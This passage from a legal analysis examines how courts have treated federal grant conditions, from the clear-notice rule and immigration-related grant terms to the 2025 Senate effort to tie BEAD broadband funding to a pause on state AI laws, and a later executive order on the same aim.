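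*Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006) shows how strict the rule can be. Parents who win a dispute over special education can recover "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs," and the parents in this case also wanted to recover an expert's fees. The congressional committee that settled the final text had written in its report that costs should include such fees. As the Congressional Research Service explains, even this clear statement of intent was not enough for the Court to award them. Judges must ask what the statute itself tells a state official who is deciding whether to take the money.

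Congress does not have to spell out every detail of a funding condition. In *Jackson v. Birmingham Board of Education* (2005), the Court held that a school board knew it could not retaliate against someone who reported sex discrimination, partly because federal regulations had prohibited such retaliation for nearly 30 years. But the statute in *Jackson* was older than *Pennhurst*, and lower courts disagree about whether an agency can clarify a condition that a newer statute leaves unclear.

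### The condition on tax cuts

That disagreement was decisive in several cases about the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, which gave states about $195 billion to recover from the pandemic. To keep states from passing the money on as tax cuts, Congress barred them from using it to "directly or indirectly offset" a reduction in tax revenue. A state that did so would have to pay money back.

Much of the uncertainty came from the word "indirectly," because a state can move money around its budget. Suppose a state spends $500 million of federal aid on hospitals that it would otherwise have paid for itself, and then cuts income taxes by $500 million. A federal official could truthfully say that the aid made the tax cut possible, even though the aid went to hospitals. Congress also set no baseline for deciding whether a state's revenue had fallen, so states did not know whether to compare it with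 an earlier year or with what the old tax rates would have raised.

Three federal appeals courts found the condition too unclear to enforce: the Sixth Circuit in *Kentucky v. Yellen* (2022), the Eleventh in *West Virginia v. Treasury* (2023) and the Fifth in *Texas v. Yellen* (2024). The Treasury Department argued that its regulations had settled these questions by setting inflation-adjusted revenue from fiscal 2019 as the baseline and letting states pay for tax cuts with economic growth, tax increases or certain spending cuts. This was the government's best argument, because agencies fill in such details in nearly every grant program.

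The courts gave different reasons for rejecting the argument that a regulation could clarify the condition. The Fifth Circuit said that a regulation cannot cure an ambiguity in the statute. The Eleventh Circuit accepted that regulations can sometimes "fill in gaps," but found that Congress had provided no "ascertainable condition" to fill in. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that Congress had to clarify this condition itself because taxation is central to state sovereignty.

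The Eleventh Circuit's approach seems the most workable, since the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, taken literally, would threaten many ordinary grant rules. The Eleventh Circuit applied its approach in 2026 to a Florida lawsuit over college accreditation. Students can receive federal aid only if a federally approved body has accredited their college. These bodies have different standards, but the court held that the condition was clear enough because a college can find out what the standards are.

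Other states lost without a ruling on whether the tax condition was clear. A state can sue in federal court only if it has standing, meaning an actual or imminent injury that the court could remedy. Missouri asked for a declaration that the condition covered only the deliberate use of aid to pay for a tax cut. In *Missouri v. Yellen* (2022), the Eighth Circuit ruled that Missouri lacked standing because it was objecting to a broad interpretation that the Treasury had not adopted.

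Ohio won in the district court, but in *Ohio v. Yellen* (2022) the Sixth Circuit held that the case was moot. The Treasury had disavowed the interpretation Ohio feared, and the state had not shown that it planned a tax cut the regulations would penalize. Tennessee avoided mootness in *Kentucky v. Yellen* by pointing to the cost of the accounting the regulations required. An agency may therefore be able to end a lawsuit by narrowing an unclear condition, even in a court that would not uphold the condition on the basis of the agency's clarification.

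### The sanctuary order and the police grants

Congress wrote the tax condition, though poorly, whereas the main objection in the immigration cases was that the executive branch had written the conditions. "Sanctuary" policies typically limit how far local police help enforce civil immigration law, under which the government deports people, but may still let them help in criminal cases (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Under a federal statute known as section 1373, states and localities may not stop their officials from sharing information about a person's immigration status with federal authorities, but the statute does not mention grants.

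In January 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to deny grants to jurisdictions that refused to comply with section 1373. San Francisco and Santa Clara County sued. The government defended the order as a use of the president's "bully pulpit," as Judge Margaret McKeown (2026) recalls in *County of King v. Turner*. The Ninth Circuit rejected that defense in 2018 because the order plainly directed agencies to attach the condition, which Congress had not authorized.

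The Justice Department had a better argument for a condition on the Byrne grants, the main federal aid for state and local criminal justice. Applicants for these formula grants must certify that they will comply with "all other applicable Federal laws," and for fiscal 2017 and 2018 the department counted section 1373 as one of those laws.

The First, Third and Seventh Circuits held that "applicable" laws were those that apply to the grant, such as rules for recipients of federal money. Section 1373, by contrast, binds a city whether or not it takes a grant. The Seventh Circuit worried that the department's reading would let the attorney general choose almost any federal law and withhold police money over it. It also held that adding conditions without authority violated both the statute and the constitutional separation of powers.

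The Second Circuit disagreed in *New York v. Department of Justice* (2020), a case brought by seven states and New York City. Congress had required a certification "in a form acceptable to the Attorney General," and the judges read "form" to cover the certification's content as well as its layout. They also thought that "applicable" law ordinarily means any law that binds the applicant. The Second Circuit's reading of "applicable" is the more natural one. But it is hard to believe that Congress fixed each state's share by formula and then, in a phrase about certification, let the attorney general withhold it over laws unrelated to the grant.

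The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement. The states and the city asked it to review the ruling, but in 2021 the Biden administration agreed to drop the conditions and release the money. New York's attorney general put the sum at over $30 million.

The Ninth Circuit had already upheld a milder version in *City of Los Angeles v. Barr* (2019). It allowed the Justice Department to favor applications that focused on immigration enforcement when scoring them for a competitive policing grant. The court saw this preference as only encouragement because cities could apply without that focus.

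Congress can also write the condition itself. In 2025 it limited new Byrne program money to governments in "full compliance" with section 1373. A state challenging this term cannot argue that the executive invented it, though the constitutional limits on funding conditions still apply.

### Transport and emergency grants since 2025

Trump's second administration attached immigration terms to far more money. In April 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wrote to everyone receiving money from his department, and the department's new grant terms required "cooperating with and not impeding" Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Twenty states sued in Rhode Island. In his *Memorandum and Order*, Chief Judge John McConnell (2025) described the question as whether the executive could "leverage all federal transportation funding" to make states help with civil immigration enforcement.

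McConnell ruled for the states on November 4. He wrote that Congress could have tried to impose such a condition, but he found no sign that it had. He also called the condition "so obviously unrelated" to the department's work, according to FreightWaves' *Judge rejects DOT's immigration enforcement tie*. In *Dole*, the Supreme Court connected the drinking age to highway money through drunk driving, but McConnell found no comparable link between deportation and road building plausible.

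The judge struck the condition from all Transportation Department grants, including those to states that had not sued, as Kaplan Kirsch's *Federal District Court Invalidates "Immigration Enforcement Condition" on Transportation Grants Nationwide* (2025) notes. The Justice Department filed a notice of appeal on January 2, 2026, but never pursued it. Other courts do not have to follow a district judge's reasoning, so ENR's *DOJ Abandons Appeal Cementing Ruling on DOT Grant Conditions* goes too far in calling the matter "settled law." But the government also declined to defend the same term in *County of King*, which suggests its own lawyers thought the argument weak.

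The Department of Homeland Security put immigration terms on every grant it administers and justified them by citing its broad security mission. Judge William Smith, also in Rhode Island, rejected this argument in September 2025 because the grants at issue paid for things like disaster relief, fire safety and dam safety. He found the terms ambiguous, unrelated to the grants and coercive, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. The department's argument would be more convincing for a grant to prevent terrorism than for one to inspect dams, but it used the same terms for both.

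Huberfeld and Lawrence would have judges examine such department-wide terms more closely than ordinary grant rules. In *Executive Conditions* (Huberfeld and Lawrence, 2026), they single out conditions that the executive branch has "compounded" across separate statutory programs. This is a sensible way to identify the risky cases, because an official who adds one term to dozens of programs at once is unlikely to have considered what Congress wanted from each.

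The administration has tried again despite its court losses. In July 2026 a group of states filed a new complaint about the Homeland Security Department's emergency grants (Plaintiff States, 2026). They alleged that at least $148 million of their $740 million in security grants, or 20%, depended on new demands about elections. They also said that the department's standard terms for 2026 included immigration conditions "essentially identical" to those Smith had struck down.

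On September 28 a federal judge ruled against the election terms, finding that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had no "authority to extract unfunded reforms from states" (Knutson 2026, *Judge strikes down Trump's bid to cut states' anti-terror funds*). In October, 20 states and the District of Columbia told the Rhode Island court that the department was still making grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement (Law360, *States Say DHS Tying Grants To Immigration Agenda, Again*).

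Other lawsuits challenge the terms on immigration, diversity and gender that the Agriculture Department adopted for all its grants. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USDA imposes conditions on grants and agreements* lists suits by Massachusetts and by several nonprofit groups.

The *Amended Complaint* filed by Illinois and other states (State of Illinois, 2026) alleges that the White House budget office directed agencies to cut funding to particular states over immigration policy and political hostility. Such cuts may be harder to fight than written conditions, under which a state at least knows what it must do to keep its money.

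### Housing grants and the government's best case

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit gave the new conditions their most detailed review so far, and one of its three judges made a serious argument in their favor. *County of King v. Turner* concerned 31 cities, counties and local agencies with billions of dollars in grants at risk. The Transportation Department had required recipients to certify that they ran no unlawful diversity programs, in addition to its immigration term. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had added terms to homelessness grants it had already awarded. Recipients could not use the money to promote "gender ideology," elective abortion or illegal immigration, and had to verify that people receiving benefits were eligible under immigration law.

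HUD relied on a clause that lets it set "other terms and conditions" needed to run the program "in an effective and efficient manner." The clause ends a list of seven specific duties, such as reporting on progress and considering children's schooling when placing families in shelters. McKeown, writing for the majority, concluded that HUD could use the clause to add terms similar to those listed, but not to pursue unrelated policies. She gave the example of a case manager who uses a transgender visitor's chosen name while finding the person a safe shelter. The statute allows this, but HUD might call it promoting gender ideology and end the grant.

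Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented on most points. He argued that Congress had used flexible words and so left HUD to judge what was effective, and that judges should step in only when the agency goes clearly beyond those words. He reasoned that money spent on political causes is not available for housing. He also saw no common theme in the seven duties that would narrow the final clause. His argument is strongest for abortion, which is not among the services Congress listed for these grants. It is weaker for the ban on any use that "by design or effect" promotes illegal immigration, because a shelter could hardly know in advance which of its services would have that effect.

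McKeown replied that if a policy disagreement could make a grant ineffective, it was "difficult to imagine" a term that HUD could not impose. In his dissent, Bumatay says little about where he would draw the line. Still, the Supreme Court has sometimes read broad wording generously. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), it let the health secretary require hospitals and other facilities to vaccinate their staff against COVID-19 as a condition of receiving Medicare and Medicaid money. The statutory wording covered only requirements necessary for patients' "health and safety," but a vaccine rule fits those words far better than a rule on gender ideology fits a program for housing the homeless.

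The verification term also failed for lack of clear notice. Recipients had to use SAVE, a federal system for checking immigration status, or an "equivalent" that the government approved. Congress had told the attorney general to write verification rules, but no attorney general had ever finished them. The government admitted in court that another system would probably count as equivalent only if the government later approved it. Citing *Pennhurst*, the majority held that a local government cannot knowingly accept such an open-ended duty. Bumatay thought HUD could reasonably insist on SAVE, which local governments can use for free.

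The government won on one point, and may require recipients to promise not to discriminate in the programs that receive federal money, but not in their other activities. The ruling is preliminary, and the majority did not decide whether the conditions also violated the constitutional limits on the spending power.

Democratic administrations have lost such cases too. In 2024 and 2025, federal judges in Texas and Kentucky held that the Biden administration had violated the clear-notice rule by reading a ban on sex discrimination in schools to cover sexual orientation or gender identity.

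### Which court can hear the case

The government often argues that a state has sued in the wrong court. Under the Tucker Act, contract claims against the United States go to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award damages, but it cannot order an agency to keep funding a grant or protect the money while a case is pending, as an essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation explains. States prefer the district courts, which can block an agency decision during the case and set it aside if it is unlawful.

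The Supreme Court addressed this dispute in two emergency orders in 2025, without full argument. In *Department of Education v. California*, it found that a district judge probably lacked the power to make the department resume payments on canceled grants. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, four justices would have let the district court's whole ruling stand and four would have suspended all of it, so Justice Amy Coney Barrett's vote decided the outcome. She thought that challenges to canceled grants belonged in the claims court, but that a district court could probably review the agency guidance behind the cancellations.

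Because of this division, a state facing a new condition can probably ask a district court to strike it down before it takes effect, but if the state waits until the agency cancels a grant, it may have to seek the money in the claims court. The states in the transportation case avoided that risk by suing before a June 2025 application deadline. But the Congressional Research Service points out that neither order directly decided which court should hear challenges to conditions.

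Appeals courts have differed on what lower courts can order in funding disputes. In March 2026 the First Circuit upheld an order against the administration's general freeze on federal spending, but removed the part requiring agencies to pay out grants they had already awarded. The law firm Feldesman warned in *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026) that the claims court might be unable to repair the harm.

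In *Sustainability Institute v. Trump* (2026), the Fourth Circuit went further and held that a district court could not hear the statutory challenges to frozen or canceled grants, because only the grant agreements entitled the recipients to the money. A state with a formula grant would have a stronger argument that a district court could hear its challenge, because a statute fixes its share.

In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about canceled research grants at the University of California, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026). The refusal sets no precedent, so the uncertainty remains.

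### Results before a court rules

An agency can sometimes get states to comply long before a judge decides whether it had the authority to pressure them. The Transportation Department has pressed states to cancel commercial driver's licenses issued to immigrants in ways it believed broke federal rules. In May 2026 federal officials said they had taken action against 26 states and prompted the revocation of more than 28,000 licenses (Rahman, 2026, *Trump admin dealt legal blow over immigrant truckers*).

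New York refused to revoke nearly 33,000 licenses, the Associated Press reports in *Appeals court says US wrongly withheld highway funds to NY* (2026). The state had issued licenses for five years, and renewed them for eight, even when a driver's immigration papers expired sooner. The department decided to withhold more than $73 million in highway money for fiscal 2027. On November 13, 2026, the Second Circuit ruled for the state because the regulations then in force had not required the licenses to expire when the papers did.

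The same court had interpreted the attorney general's authority broadly in 2020, but in this case it would not let an agency penalize a state under a rule that did not yet exist. New York kept its licenses and its highway money. The ruling does not by itself restore licenses that other states revoked under pressure, and some of those licenses may have violated rules that were in force.

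## The 2025 Senate plan to tie broadband grants to a pause on state AI laws

Many of the immigration conditions failed in court because Congress had not written them. In June 2025, Senate Republicans tried to write a condition against state AI laws into statute. States would have had to stop enforcing those laws to receive new money from BEAD, the broadband grant program. Senators then argued for weeks over whether the plan also put states' existing BEAD grants at risk.

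BEAD's $42.45 billion for extending high-speed internet is the largest single federal investment in broadband, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025). The program divides the money among 56 states and territories, using a formula based largely on how many homes and businesses lack service, and they pass it on to internet providers. Texas has the largest share, $3.3 billion, and the U.S. Virgin Islands the smallest, $27.1 million. In December 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, announced that it had obligated, or legally committed, the full amount to the states. But a state also needed NTIA to approve its final plan before building could start. On June 6, 2025, NTIA changed the rules and withdrew the three final approvals it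 had given, so every state again needed its approval. The states' building plans would eventually leave roughly $21 billion unused.

### Why the House ban became a funding condition

The House passed its version of the budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The bill's AI section, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), set a ten-year ban on enforcing any state or local law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI or automated decision systems. It exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties and laws that make AI easier to deploy. It also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its own computer systems with AI, but none of that money was for the states.

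Republicans, who held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, were using a procedure called reconciliation, which allows a bill to pass with a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents prevent a final vote by refusing to end debate. Parties with narrow majorities therefore try to pass major policies through reconciliation (Gould, 2024).

The Byrd rule limits what such a bill can contain. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) sets out six tests, two of which mattered for the pause on state AI laws. A provision must change federal spending or revenue, or the "terms and conditions" under which the government spends or collects money. Its budget effect must also be more than "merely incidental" to its policy effect. The Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, reviews the text in advance. If a senator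 objects to a provision on the floor and the presiding officer agrees that it breaks the rule, supporters need 60 votes to keep it.

Small differences in drafting can decide whether a provision passes. In 2015 Republicans wanted to repeal the Affordable Care Act's requirement that most people have health insurance. The parliamentarian advised that they could not repeal it through reconciliation but could reduce the tax penalty for breaking it to zero.

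The House's ban on state AI laws had little chance of passing these tests, because deleting it would not have changed what the Commerce Department spent on computers. Even a supporter, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, told Fortune (2025) he was unsure it could get through Senate procedure. A rule on which states may receive a grant looks much more like a term of spending. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* reports that an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee confirmed the Byrd rule had prompted the switch from a ban to a funding condition.

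### What the Senate text required

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the committee, released the first Senate version on June 5. TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces the text, which would have amended the BEAD statute in five ways:

- Congress would add $500 million to BEAD, and states could use BEAD money to build infrastructure for AI as well as broadband.
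- States could not enforce laws regulating AI for ten years.
- NTIA could not obligate BEAD money to a state that broke this ban.
- States would have to certify in their BEAD reports that they were complying.
- NTIA could deobligate the grant of a state that was not complying, which means withdrawing money it had already committed.

Cruz's drafters copied most of the ban from the House bill but dropped the exemption for criminal penalties. The ban applied to every state eligible for BEAD, and all 50 are eligible, so read literally it would have bound even a state that took none of the new money. In *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes this first version as still a standalone preemption measure.

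The other exemptions were also narrower than they looked. A state could keep enforcing a law that removed obstacles to AI, placed no special requirements on AI, and charged no unfair fees. The "and" apparently meant that a law had to meet all three tests. An ordinary consumer protection law would fail the first test because its main purpose is not to help AI spread. A state would then have to argue that the law did not regulate AI at all.

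On June 25, Cruz published a revised text that called the ban a "temporary pause." The ban now covered only states to which NTIA obligated BEAD money after the bill became law. NTIA would use $25 million of the $500 million to negotiate bulk contracts for AI infrastructure, and states that took the new money would have to use those contracts or find terms at least as good. People familiar with the review told Axios (2025) that the contracts had helped the provision pass it, and Axios reported that parts of the provision now had a small estimated effect on the budget.

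### Which money was at risk

Cruz insisted that the revised condition applied only to the new money. According to his committee's summary, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a state that did not want a share of the $500 million could ignore the pause. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the whole $42.45 billion was at risk. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she used Utah as an example. NTIA had obligated $317 million to the state, which had 41,535 homes and small businesses without high-speed internet. Utah also had a law requiring businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. Cantwell supposed that Utah did not want any of the new money:

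1. Utah would still have to certify in its BEAD reports that it was complying with the pause.
2. Until it did, it could not commit its $317 million to internet providers. No state had yet committed money to providers, so the whole sum would be frozen.
3. NTIA could deobligate the $317 million if Utah failed to comply.
4. NTIA could then offer Utah the same money again. This would be a new obligation, so the pause would come with it.
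5. If Utah refused, NTIA could give the money to other states, but only to those that had agreed to pause their own AI laws.

Cruz's office replied that NTIA had already obligated all the existing BEAD funds and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed the condition covered only the new $500 million. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reports this exchange. If that is right, Utah could keep both its AI law and its $317 million.

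Cruz had the better reading of the pause itself. NTIA had committed Utah's money in 2024, so the pause would not apply to Utah if it took no new money. Utah could then truthfully certify that it was complying, and NTIA would have no violation to punish in the third step. Cantwell pointed out that the funding bar also mentioned money obligated for "any other subgrantee," which could describe Utah's later payments to internet providers. But that bar applied only to those not complying with the pause or the contract rules.

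The power to deobligate was a more serious problem for Cruz. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) noted that this power covered all "grant funds," regardless of when a state had received them or from which appropriation. A state that accepted even a little new money and then broke the pause, perhaps by accident, could therefore lose its entire BEAD grant. They also noted that the pause could reach states that took no new money. NTIA could deobligate a state's money for another reason, such as poor performance, and the pause would apply when it committed the money again. This recommitment is also the fourth step of Cantwell's example.

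NTIA might have been able to pressure states without deobligating any money. The Center for American Progress thought NTIA would more likely claim that the pause applied to all BEAD money and delay a state's final plan until the state accepted the pause. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave critics a reason to worry when he wrote that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI," which a voluntary program could do only if almost every state joined.

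Few states would have joined for the new money alone. If NTIA had divided the $475 million left after the $25 million for contracts in the same proportions as the original grants, Utah would have received about $3.6 million. To get it, the state would have had to suspend its AI law for ten years and put $317 million at risk. A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) predicted in a letter to Senate leaders that many states with AI laws and healthy budgets would decline, "leaving the patchwork intact." The plan was probably too weak to achieve what its supporters wanted if Cruz read it correctly. If Cantwell was right, it would have put strong pressure on every state but been much harder to defend under the Byrd rule.

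### Whether companies could have sued

A state that breaks a funding condition normally risks losing money. Bullock and Arnold thought that AI companies could probably also have sued to stop a state from enforcing its AI laws. Under Cruz's text, no covered state "may enforce" a law regulating AI, and the text did not make the loss of funds the only remedy. The Airline Deregulation Act has similar wording, and courts have let private companies sue under it, with *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) as the leading case.

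Arnold and Bullock (2025) explain in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that a company could have used the pause in two ways. If it expected a state to sue, it could have asked a federal court to declare that the state could not enforce its AI law. If the state had already sued, the company could have raised the pause as a defense and asked the court to dismiss the case.

Private lawsuits would have made the condition work much more like preemption. NTIA might overlook a minor violation or negotiate with the state, but a company facing a penalty would have no reason to do either. A state might also have been unable to end the pause by returning the money, because the plan did not clearly provide for that.

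Giving companies a right to sue also created a problem under the Byrd rule, because Cruz was defending the pause as a necessary term of a grant. Arnold and Bullock accepted that a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could be a term of a grant. But a company's right to sue would affect people who were not parties to the grant, possibly years after the state had received the money, and would have no effect on federal spending. They proposed making the denial or withdrawal of the new money the only penalty, which would also have removed the threat to existing grants.

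### The parliamentarian's rulings

The parliamentarian first cleared the provision on the weekend of June 21, but by June 26 she had reopened her review. Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* quotes Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican who opposed the provision, calling the move "unusual but wonderful." Cantwell said the drafters had to rewrite the text. A person familiar with the matter said the problem was that it was unclear which pool of money the pause applied to.

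According to Senate Democrats in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, the Senate parliamentarian approved the provision again on June 27, as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million. Cruz said the issue was settled, but the ruling gave Cantwell much of what she wanted, since Cruz could no longer use the old grants as leverage without risking an objection under the Byrd rule.

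The Senate released another draft the same day. The Center for American Progress thought it fixed nearly every problem with existing BEAD money, but Arnold and Bullock wrote that both their objections still applied to the June 30 version. Cruz's office accepted that states could lose existing BEAD money if they took the new funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). The reported ruling did not address private lawsuits.

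### The case for a pause

Supporters wanted to spare companies from following different AI rules in each state. Twenty-eight states and the Virgin Islands had adopted more than 75 AI measures in the first half of 2025, according to Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025). Cruz's committee collected endorsements in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said the cost of complying with many state laws kept new companies out of the market, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce expected small businesses to suffer most. The committee argued that no single state should set AI rules for the whole country, and that overregulation would help China.

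This argument is strongest for laws on how companies build AI models, such as California's requirement that developers publish information about their training data, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. The argument is weaker for the bans on rent-setting software in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis, and for state laws on robocalls and election deepfakes. These laws govern how people use the technology in a particular place, and national companies already deal with such local differences. None of the endorsements names two state laws that a company could not obey at the same time, though complying with many laws can be expensive even when they don't conflict.

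A funding condition was also a poor way to make the rules uniform. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, complained specifically about California and Colorado, but those states, like any others, could keep their laws by declining the money. In *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD*, the International Center for Law & Economics supported a pause but called the link to broadband a "blunt instrument" and the two policy areas unrelated. Cruz had a partial answer under the relatedness limit from *Dole*, since states could spend the new money on AI infrastructure. That answer would not have worked for existing grants meant for rural internet service.

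Neither the House ban nor Cruz's plan replaced the state rules with federal safeguards or set a deadline for Congress to write them. The National Retail Federation and the Consumer Technology Association argued that a pause would give Congress time to agree on national standards. But Congress had passed few AI rules. One exception was a bill on intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones, which Fortune expected Trump to sign that May. A ten-year pause would have made it less urgent to pass more rules, at least for the companies that wanted relief from state laws.

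The plan would have left some regulation of AI in place. Cruz said that participating states could still enforce general laws, such as those on consumer protection and intellectual property, and states that declined the money would have kept all their rules. But people in participating states could have lost protections written specifically for AI. Colorado, for example, had passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, and the Senate plan contained no federal version of that duty.

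### The Blackburn-Cruz deal and the 99-1 vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the provision's main Republican critics. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act to stop people from using AI to copy artists' voices and likenesses. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause from ten years to five. Their deal also let states keep enforcing laws on matters such as children's online safety and the use of a person's name, image or voice, if those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

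The proviso undermined the exemption. A law against AI voice copies falls more heavily on AI than on other technology because it was written to address AI. The coalition of over 130 organizations warned that the ELVIS Act would probably fail the test, and that companies could use the vague wording to challenge almost any state law. Cantwell made a similar point about old robocall laws in *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. Some of these laws treat automatic dialing differently from calls by real people, so they might not count as "generally applicable." The deal also left private lawsuits possible.

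Blackburn abandoned the agreement on June 30 and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children and online privacy (Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). She therefore objected mainly to the lack of federal safeguards, and left room for preemption once Congress had provided them.

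Other opponents had different reasons. Hawley wanted AI to be regulated. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders defended the states' authority and doubted that Congress would act if tech companies lobbied against it. Cantwell stressed the danger to broadband and the breadth of the term "automated decision system," which she thought could cover software that sets insurance prices or utility rates. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the provision, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which Cantwell's side issued. The conservative Heritage Foundation also opposed it.

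Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Cruz had suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one.

The margin greatly overstates how many senators opposed the idea. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after his deal with Blackburn collapsed, and other supporters had little reason to defend a provision that was going to fail. The earlier count was much closer. Removal needed four Republican votes if every Democrat supported it. Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had opposed the provision by late June, and Susan Collins of Maine cosponsored the amendment to remove it, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly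 passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The provision therefore probably lacked a majority, but most Republican senators may well have been willing to accept it. Trump signed the budget bill on July 4 without a pause on state AI laws.

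## The 2025 executive order and the unspent broadband money

Three weeks after the Senate removed the pause on state AI laws from the budget bill, the White House turned to grants that federal agencies already controlled. Its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 advised agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" before giving it money. In December, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and to bar states that had them from roughly $21 billion in unspent money from the BEAD broadband program. Both steps were due by March 11, 2026. In early December there was still no public sign that Commerce had done either, and no state is known to have lost a grant over its AI laws.

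### The Action Plan's advice

The plan contained 103 recommendations, mostly on subjects such as data centers, government purchasing and exports. MeriTalk quotes from the passage on state laws, under which the Office of Management and Budget (which oversees agency spending for the president) would work with agencies that had "AI-related discretionary funding programs." Those agencies would limit a state's funding if the state's AI rules might "hinder the effectiveness" of the grant.

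That test is fairly modest, because the agency has to decide only whether a state's rules get in the way of the project the grant pays for. A state ban on AI tutors in public schools would plainly affect a grant to try out AI tutors, while a state law on AI in hiring would not. An agency that applied the test honestly would have little trouble meeting the relatedness limit.

The plan also covered only discretionary grants, where agencies have the most freedom. *One Bad NOFO? (2025)*, a study of how agencies influence grant recipients' use of AI, explains that an agency can set priorities and terms before it awards a grant but can rarely add rules once funding has begun.

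The phrase "regulatory climate" was the weak point because an agency could use it to mark a state down for its laws, its pending bills or its governor's speeches. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025) predicted lawsuits that would depend partly on which funds the administration tried to withhold.

### What Trump ordered in December

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, with Senator Cruz and Commerce Secretary Lutnick beside him. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) criticizes "50 different regulatory regimes" and state laws that make companies "embed ideological bias within models." Its example is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which Trump claimed might force AI models to produce false results. At the signing, his AI adviser, David Sacks, said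 there were more than 1,000 state AI bills and that over 100 had passed.

Section 4 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies "onerous" ones that conflict with federal policy. The order defines that policy as keeping the United States dominant in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It doesn't define "onerous," but the list must at least include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

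The disclosure category could cover laws on frontier models, because they require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A November draft of the order criticized one such law, California's SB 53, by name. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025) reports that the final order omitted that paragraph. The omission gave California little legal protection, since Commerce could still list SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) presumed that Colorado's law would be listed.

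**The bar on BEAD money (section 5(a)).** Within the same 90 days, NTIA had to issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." The notice also had to describe how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects and the growth of AI services that need fast networks. Trump was in effect telling NTIA to argue that the funding condition was related to the broadband program before the agency had studied whether it was.

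INCOMPAS, a trade association of telecom and technology companies, praised the order for aligning spending on networks with AI policy. AI services depend on fast connections, and useful services give people a reason to subscribe to broadband. But a state's rule on hiring software does not make it harder to build broadband networks in rural areas.

Section 5(a) does not specify how a state could become eligible again. Repealing the law would presumably be enough. A state that kept its law but stopped enforcing it would regain eligibility only if NTIA's notice allowed for that.

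Section 5(b) of the order required every agency to assess its discretionary grants and determine whether it could attach an AI condition to them. Under that condition, states without a conflicting AI law would have to refrain from enacting one, and states that already had one would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the grant.

Section 5(b) covers far more money and more state laws than the BEAD provision. It applies to any state law that conflicts with the order's policy, so agencies need not wait for Commerce's list. It also omits the Action Plan's test of whether a state's rules would hinder the grant. But Trump told agencies only to determine whether they could impose the condition, and he set no deadline.

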